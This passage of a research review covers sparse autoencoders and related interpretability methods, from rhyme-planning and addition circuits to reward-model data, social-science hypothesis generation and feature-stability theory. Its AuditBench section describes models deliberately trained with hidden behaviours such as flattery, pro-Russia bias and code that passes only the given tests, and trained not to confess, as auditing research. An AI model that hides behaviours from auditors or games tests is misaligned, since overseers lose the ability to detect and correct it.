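Lindsey and colleagues looked for concepts in a model's own computation instead of in a dataset. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that Peng and colleagues group with SAEs. An SAE learns features that reconstruct a representation, while a transcoder learns features that reproduce what the model's MLP layers compute. This lets researchers trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features and graphed the important influences for each prompt.

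In one case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

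To test whether this was a plan, the researchers changed those features and let the model continue. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. In the carrot poem, changing the planned word worked only when they did it at the line break. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

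This test is a form of steering, so it acts on a concept the search has already found. The weak steering results in AxBench don't count against the test, because its purpose is to learn what a feature does in the model, which prompting can't show. But the test complicates Peng's argument that a concept, once found, can be checked without the SAE. The argument works for headlines, but Lindsey and colleagues used transcoder features both to find the plan for the rhyme and to test it, so they could have missed a real discovery if a feature had steered badly.

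The second case is simple addition. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to one for a sum near 92. Another group computes the last digit exactly, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two groups give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

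The feature for 6 + 9 was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a list of academic references, where the model was about to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, which ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

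The addition case illustrates Peng's argument better than the rhyming case. Anyone who suspected that models plan their rhymes could have trained a probe for the rhyme word at the line break, but it is much harder to imagine someone thinking to look for a 6 + 9 detector in a list of references.

Both cases show that such mechanisms exist, but not how reliably the method finds them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had missed the plan. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

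### Unexpected preferences in human feedback

Companies train language models partly on human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A model can learn to predict these choices without anyone knowing what people are responding to in the answers. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find out what that is. Movva and Emma Pierson, two of the four authors, also wrote the position paper with Peng.

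They trained each SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. A feature therefore stands for a way in which answers differ, for example that one uses emojis and the other does not. Each SAE had only 32 features, about four of them active per pair. After naming the features, the researchers estimated the effect of each on people's choices with the formula

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

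Here z is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ turns the total into a probability. Including length matters because longer answers often win regardless of their content.

The results differed widely across seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The answers that beat the refusals often contained unsafe material. On Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture a range of values, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because the annotators were mostly in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these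 choices might still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

The researchers then used the LMArena finding to repair the data. They took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature activated most strongly, reversed people's choices, and trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46%, compared with 9% for the base model and 25% expected from guessing, and its performance on other skills did not suffer. Here too, the researchers acted on a concept they had found with an SAE, and the SAE's own feature was good enough to select the pairs.

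The features have some outside support. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. In 60% of cases, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features also achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the features caused people's choices. They also report that a method without SAEs, which prompts language models and clusters their outputs, had found LMArena's safety problem too, so that discovery did not depend on an SAE.

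*What's in My Human Feedback?* studies what people like in models' answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to find differences between one model's answers and another's.

### Uses by other groups in social science

Researchers outside Peng's group have started to adapt HypotheSAEs, and its results on speeches show why they might want to. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request used to move business along. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the phrase probably reflects which party was running the proceedings more than what the parties believed.

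*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) presents a method that lets researchers name such a distorting factor in advance. The method divides the texts into groups, such as policy discussion and procedural talk. Within each group, it subtracts the group's average from every feature and from the outcome, so the regression uses only differences between texts in the same group. It also gives texts in rare groups more weight. If 80% of procedural speeches but only 40% of policy speeches were by Republicans, a feature that only detected procedure would no longer help predict a speaker's party.

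In tests with planted topics, this method recovered rare topics much better than the original selection step. When the topics were rarest, its F1 score was 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the original step. Giving GPT-4.1 a sample of the texts and asking it for hypotheses scored 0.09 or less. The method fails if a difference points in opposite directions in different groups, and Xu and colleagues offer a second version for that case.

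They also tried the method on the speeches and on transcripts of mathematics lessons, where the outcome was how well teachers dealt with pupils' mistakes. For the lessons, they adjusted for time spent managing behaviour. The original method's hypotheses included teachers using language that enforces compliance. The new method instead produced the hypothesis that good teachers have pupils work in small groups and explain ideas to one another. Two experts for each dataset rated the helpfulness of the hypotheses that only one method had found. The new method's averaged 3.1 out of 5, and the original's averaged 2.5. The averages cover only five hypotheses per method, so they are weak evidence that the new method is better, but they do suggest that the approach can be useful to people who know a subject well.

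HypotheSAEs also needs thousands of texts to train its SAE, while many surveys and experiments in economics have only a few hundred responses. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, avoids this training by using an SAE that others have already trained on a language model. For each response, he records which of about 10,000 features are active, then tests every feature for a difference between groups. With so many tests, some differences will appear by chance, so he uses a procedure that limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, for a k the researcher chooses. Features are named only if they pass this procedure.

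Carlson applied this method to data from three earlier economics papers, including an experiment that gave some workers access to an AI model for a writing task. He reports that it reproduced existing findings, refined others and produced new ones. Findings from an experiment like this can be causal because the concept is the effect instead of the suspected cause. If workers are randomly given access to the AI model and a feature is then more common in their writing than in the other workers' writing, access explains the difference. The statistical guarantee covers the feature but not the accuracy of its name, which Carlson tests separately on held-out responses.

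## Tests of whether discovery needs sparse autoencoders and whether their features are stable

An SAE can lead researchers to real discoveries and still be unnecessary if another method would have found the same things. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, there was doubt that SAEs generate hypotheses any better than other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence for this doubt in their probing study, where they also used SAE features to look for flaws in their datasets. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* cites one of their finds, a feature that separated human-written from AI-written text but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This was a discovery in Peng's sense, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could also uncover spurious correlations and poor-quality data, so SAEs had no advantage.

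HypotheSAEs did beat its rivals, but they relied on language models from early 2025. Newer comparisons are more mixed.

### Newer comparisons with language models

Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and three colleagues, including Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Smith and Nanda had also worked on DeepMind's negative results. To compare AI models' answers, the team ran every answer through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of an existing SAE's 65,536 features were active anywhere in the answer. They took the 200 features whose frequency differed most between the models, renamed them, and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses.

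In the baselines, which used no SAE, a language model read the answers to each prompt side by side and listed how they differed. The researchers condensed these lists by summarising or clustering them. For every method, another model judged how often each hypothesis was true of the answers from each model being compared. A hypothesis counted as valid if the two rates differed by more than one percentage point.

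When Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, the SAE gave valid hypotheses more often than the baselines did. With only two sets of answers to compare, it did so about as often. Its coverage, the share of answers that at least one hypothesis set apart from the rest, was also higher with many models, but the same or slightly lower with two. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the baselines lose detail when they condense many observations into a short list. SAE features are a fixed list, so a computer can count them across any number of answers. Reusing the counts made the SAE two to eight times cheaper.

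On data with known answers, the SAE did not clearly outperform GPT-5. Each method had to name the genre that set one group of film descriptions apart from another. GPT-5, which read the two groups directly, scored 0.90 out of 1, and the SAE scored 0.75. When the groups differed in the tone of the writing, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the SAE 0.80. The SAE had five features to match against the right answer, while GPT-5 had one sentence.

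SAEs had a clearer advantage in finding concepts that unexpectedly occur together. The researchers hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the correlations, but a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In the training data of a model called Tulu 3, the SAE linked mathematical prompts to a feature for "hope" in the answers, many of which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this link. Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu 3 had picked up the phrase and even used it on some coding questions. An SAE of this size has about two billion pairs of features, too many for a language model to check by reading, but a computer can count how often each pair occurs together.

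Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, again including Nanda, modified both approaches and repeated the comparison in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They objected to judging hypotheses only by the difference in frequency, because a hypothesis that applies to 5% of prompts and always points to the right model gets the same score as one that applies to every prompt and points to the right model 52.5% of the time. They therefore measured separately how often a hypothesis applied and how often it was right, using 500 prompts not used in the search.

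The two approaches performed about equally on both measures and differed mainly in how they described what they found. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported that the newer one uses more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form the tables. For a model given extra training on risky financial advice, only the language-model method detected that the answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. All three comparisons involved just two models, so the results agree with those of Jiang and colleagues but don't settle whether SAEs have an advantage when comparing many models.

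Language models that test their own hypotheses pose a more serious challenge to HypotheSAEs. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to propose hypotheses about a dataset and another to choose and run the statistical tests. The first agent then refines each hypothesis based on the results, for example by controlling for a possible confounder. Such refinement could catch misleading results like the link between "I ask unanimous consent" and Republicans, which the researchers show reverses in other sessions of Congress.

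Their system found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs. The count is hard to interpret because the significance threshold adjusts for how many times the agents refine an idea but not for how many ideas they try. Better evidence comes from a manual review, in which data scientists judged fewer than 5% of the system's discoveries to be false, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods.

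Despite this result, SAEs might still find things that nobody would think to propose, because they draw their candidates from the data, whereas the agents start from ideas that are already plausible according to a language model. But that starting point did not restrict the agents to familiar ideas. Senior academics rated 88% of 25 hypotheses from the agents as moderately or strongly novel.

### Finding hidden behaviours in models

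Peng and his co-authors propose auditing as one use of SAEs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on a version of it in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents about the model, and used two ways of training the models not to confess, which makes 56 models in all.

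An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. These tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as the opening of a document for the model being tested to continue, and gave the agent all the results.

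The SAE tool, which listed the most active features at each token as the model processed 50 general prompts, gave little benefit on any type of model. Two other tools that used the model's internal activity did better, each beating ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. One was steering based on prompts that make models confess, and the other was activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

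The SAE did help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one type of model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask about specific policies. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the prompt-writing tools in 15.

The poor result came partly from the agent's failure to use the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool also had nothing like the regression that selects features in HypotheSAEs, so the agent had to pick out the suspicious features from a long list without seeing how they differed from the original model's. *AuditBench*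 is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a list of active features, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to compare models.

### Whether the features are real

A feature can have a convincing name without corresponding to anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests how easily this happens by training SAEs in which one part stays random or nearly random. In the mildest version, called soft-frozen, each feature starts with a random direction and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

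The soft-frozen SAE's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The score is a language model's accuracy at predicting from a feature's name whether a text activates it, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows three other tests for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. The detection test uses the single best feature for each concept. The editing test is an attempt to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

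| Version | What stays random | Reconstruction | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions, approximately | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | What each feature responds to, apart from a threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report detection scores of 0.69 for frozen SAEs and 0.72 for trained ones, and editing scores of 0.73 and 0.72. The frozen scores come from different versions, and no single version matches the trained SAE on every test.

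The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. The researchers calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction. But a feature doesn't have to reach the concept's direction to be useful. If r is the random starting direction and f is a concept's direction perpendicular to it, training can move the feature to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

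This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the concept, while two random directions in a space of Gemma's size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot about which concepts are in the data, which may be why its features are so easy to name.

The frozen-encoder result is harder to dismiss, because about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability even though what they respond to is random apart from a threshold. Among the SAE's 73,728 features, some will match a recognisable concept by luck, so a good name is weak evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and they did not test hypothesis generation. The most direct check on Peng's claim would be to run HypotheSAEs with a frozen SAE and count how many hypotheses survive.

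Their other experiment used artificial data, where the true features are known. They built lists of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK, the design that HypotheSAEs uses, recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three designs recovered almost none. The researchers then used more realistic frequencies, from about 1 in 16 examples for the most common features to about 1 in 300,000 for the rarest. TopK now recovered 43%, and the others 7–9%. All four still explained 71% of the variation in the data, so good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had found the right features.

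These percentages depend heavily on the setup. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of true features and how unequal their frequencies were. Existing SAEs generally recovered the features well when there were four features per number in the representation and their frequencies were similar. Recovery fell sharply as the features became more numerous and their frequencies more unequal. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per number, which is a hard case, but nobody knows which setting is closest to a real model.

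### A theory of stable features

Earlier research suggested that SAE features are unstable. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random weights, and a broad feature in a small SAE can split into narrow ones in a larger SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, nevertheless argue that a stable set of features exists. All three also wrote the position paper, so their argument is not independent support for it.

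Their theory assumes that a model builds every representation by adding together a few directions from a fixed list. They call the items on this list atomic features. An SAE usually has room for only some of them, and the "recovery principle" states which ones it is sure to find. Atomic feature i is recovered if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which the feature is active, m is the number of features in the SAE, and C is a constant. T(m) is the combined frequency of the atomic features beyond the m most common. So an SAE finds a feature if that feature is common enough compared with the combined frequency of the features the SAE has no room for.

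A small SAE could merge concepts that often occur together, such as trees and pavements, to save room. But it would then need another feature to cancel out the pavement whenever a tree appeared alone. For common concepts, the disadvantage of this extra feature outweighs the benefit of merging. The theorem requires that no two features always occur together and that the SAE allows the right number of active features per text.

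The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for about the first √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, an SAE with 4,096 features is guaranteed to find only the 64 most common, and guaranteeing twice as many would take an SAE four times the size. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

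Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory's three predictions on two large embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that many features in a small SAE will also appear in every larger one. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for one embedding model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes. The second is that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across different training data. For principal components, the directions along which the representations vary most, the figure was at most 15% and typically about 1%.

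The third prediction is that a large enough SAE will contain both broad concepts and their narrower parts. In the smallest SAE, a feature for the prefix "a" caught 96% of cases beginning "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent caught only 24%, because "ab" had its own feature. In the largest SAE, a broad feature caught 95%, alongside the separate one for "ab". This would help with discovery, since researchers could look for broad and narrow concepts in the same SAE. The temporary drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs had more active features per text, so it may come from limiting that number too strictly.

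These results partly answer the worry about random features. If two soft-frozen features from separate runs started in unrelated directions and each moved as far as possible towards the same concept, their cosine similarity would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well short of 0.7. Features that match across independent runs must therefore have learned more from the data than soft-frozen features can. Choi and colleagues also found that, on artificial data, methods with more consistent features across runs recovered more of the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90. But consistency doesn't prove that features are correct, because a method can make the same mistake in every run.

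The two papers also studied different representations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used embeddings of whole texts, as HypotheSAEs does, while Korznikov and colleagues used the inner layers of language models. Finding stable features in embeddings does not show that features are stable in inner layers, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg name studying those layers as a next step. The finding also does not show that the small SAEs in HypotheSAEs are stable, because the theory's SAEs learned from 90 million texts and the HypotheSAEs headline dataset had about 14,000.

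### Rare concepts and missed discoveries

In both papers, SAEs recover common features first. In the artificial data with realistic frequencies, almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. In the embedding models, common features were the most likely to persist in larger SAEs. The recovery principle predicts this pattern, which Korznikov and colleagues treat as a failure. It also means that SAEs are most likely to miss rare concepts. This is a problem for some of the uses Peng and his co-authors propose, such as searching patient records, where an important symptom may appear in very few records. A larger SAE should find rarer concepts, but it also needs enough texts to learn from, and making the SAE larger did not help with the headlines.

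A different training method might reduce the problem. Choi and colleagues search for the best feature activations for each input separately, instead of relying on an encoder, and use those activations to update the directions. Their method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings, including those with many rare features. On real models, where the true features are unknown, they could show only that the results were more consistent from run to run.

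The test on fresh data guards against false finds even when the features are partly random, because a concept's origin doesn't affect whether it predicts the outcome. Changing a feature and watching the output is a weaker check on claims about a model's inner workings. Partly random features did as well as trained ones in the editing test, so a successful change doesn't prove that the model itself uses that feature.

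Neither check reveals missed concepts. Researchers can measure those only when they already know the answer, as Kempf and colleagues did with a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both their SAE method and their language-model method missed the assumption. They instead detected that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the training. Both methods analyzed only the model's answers to the test prompts, where the assumption never showed. Kempf and colleagues think that a method with access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have found it.
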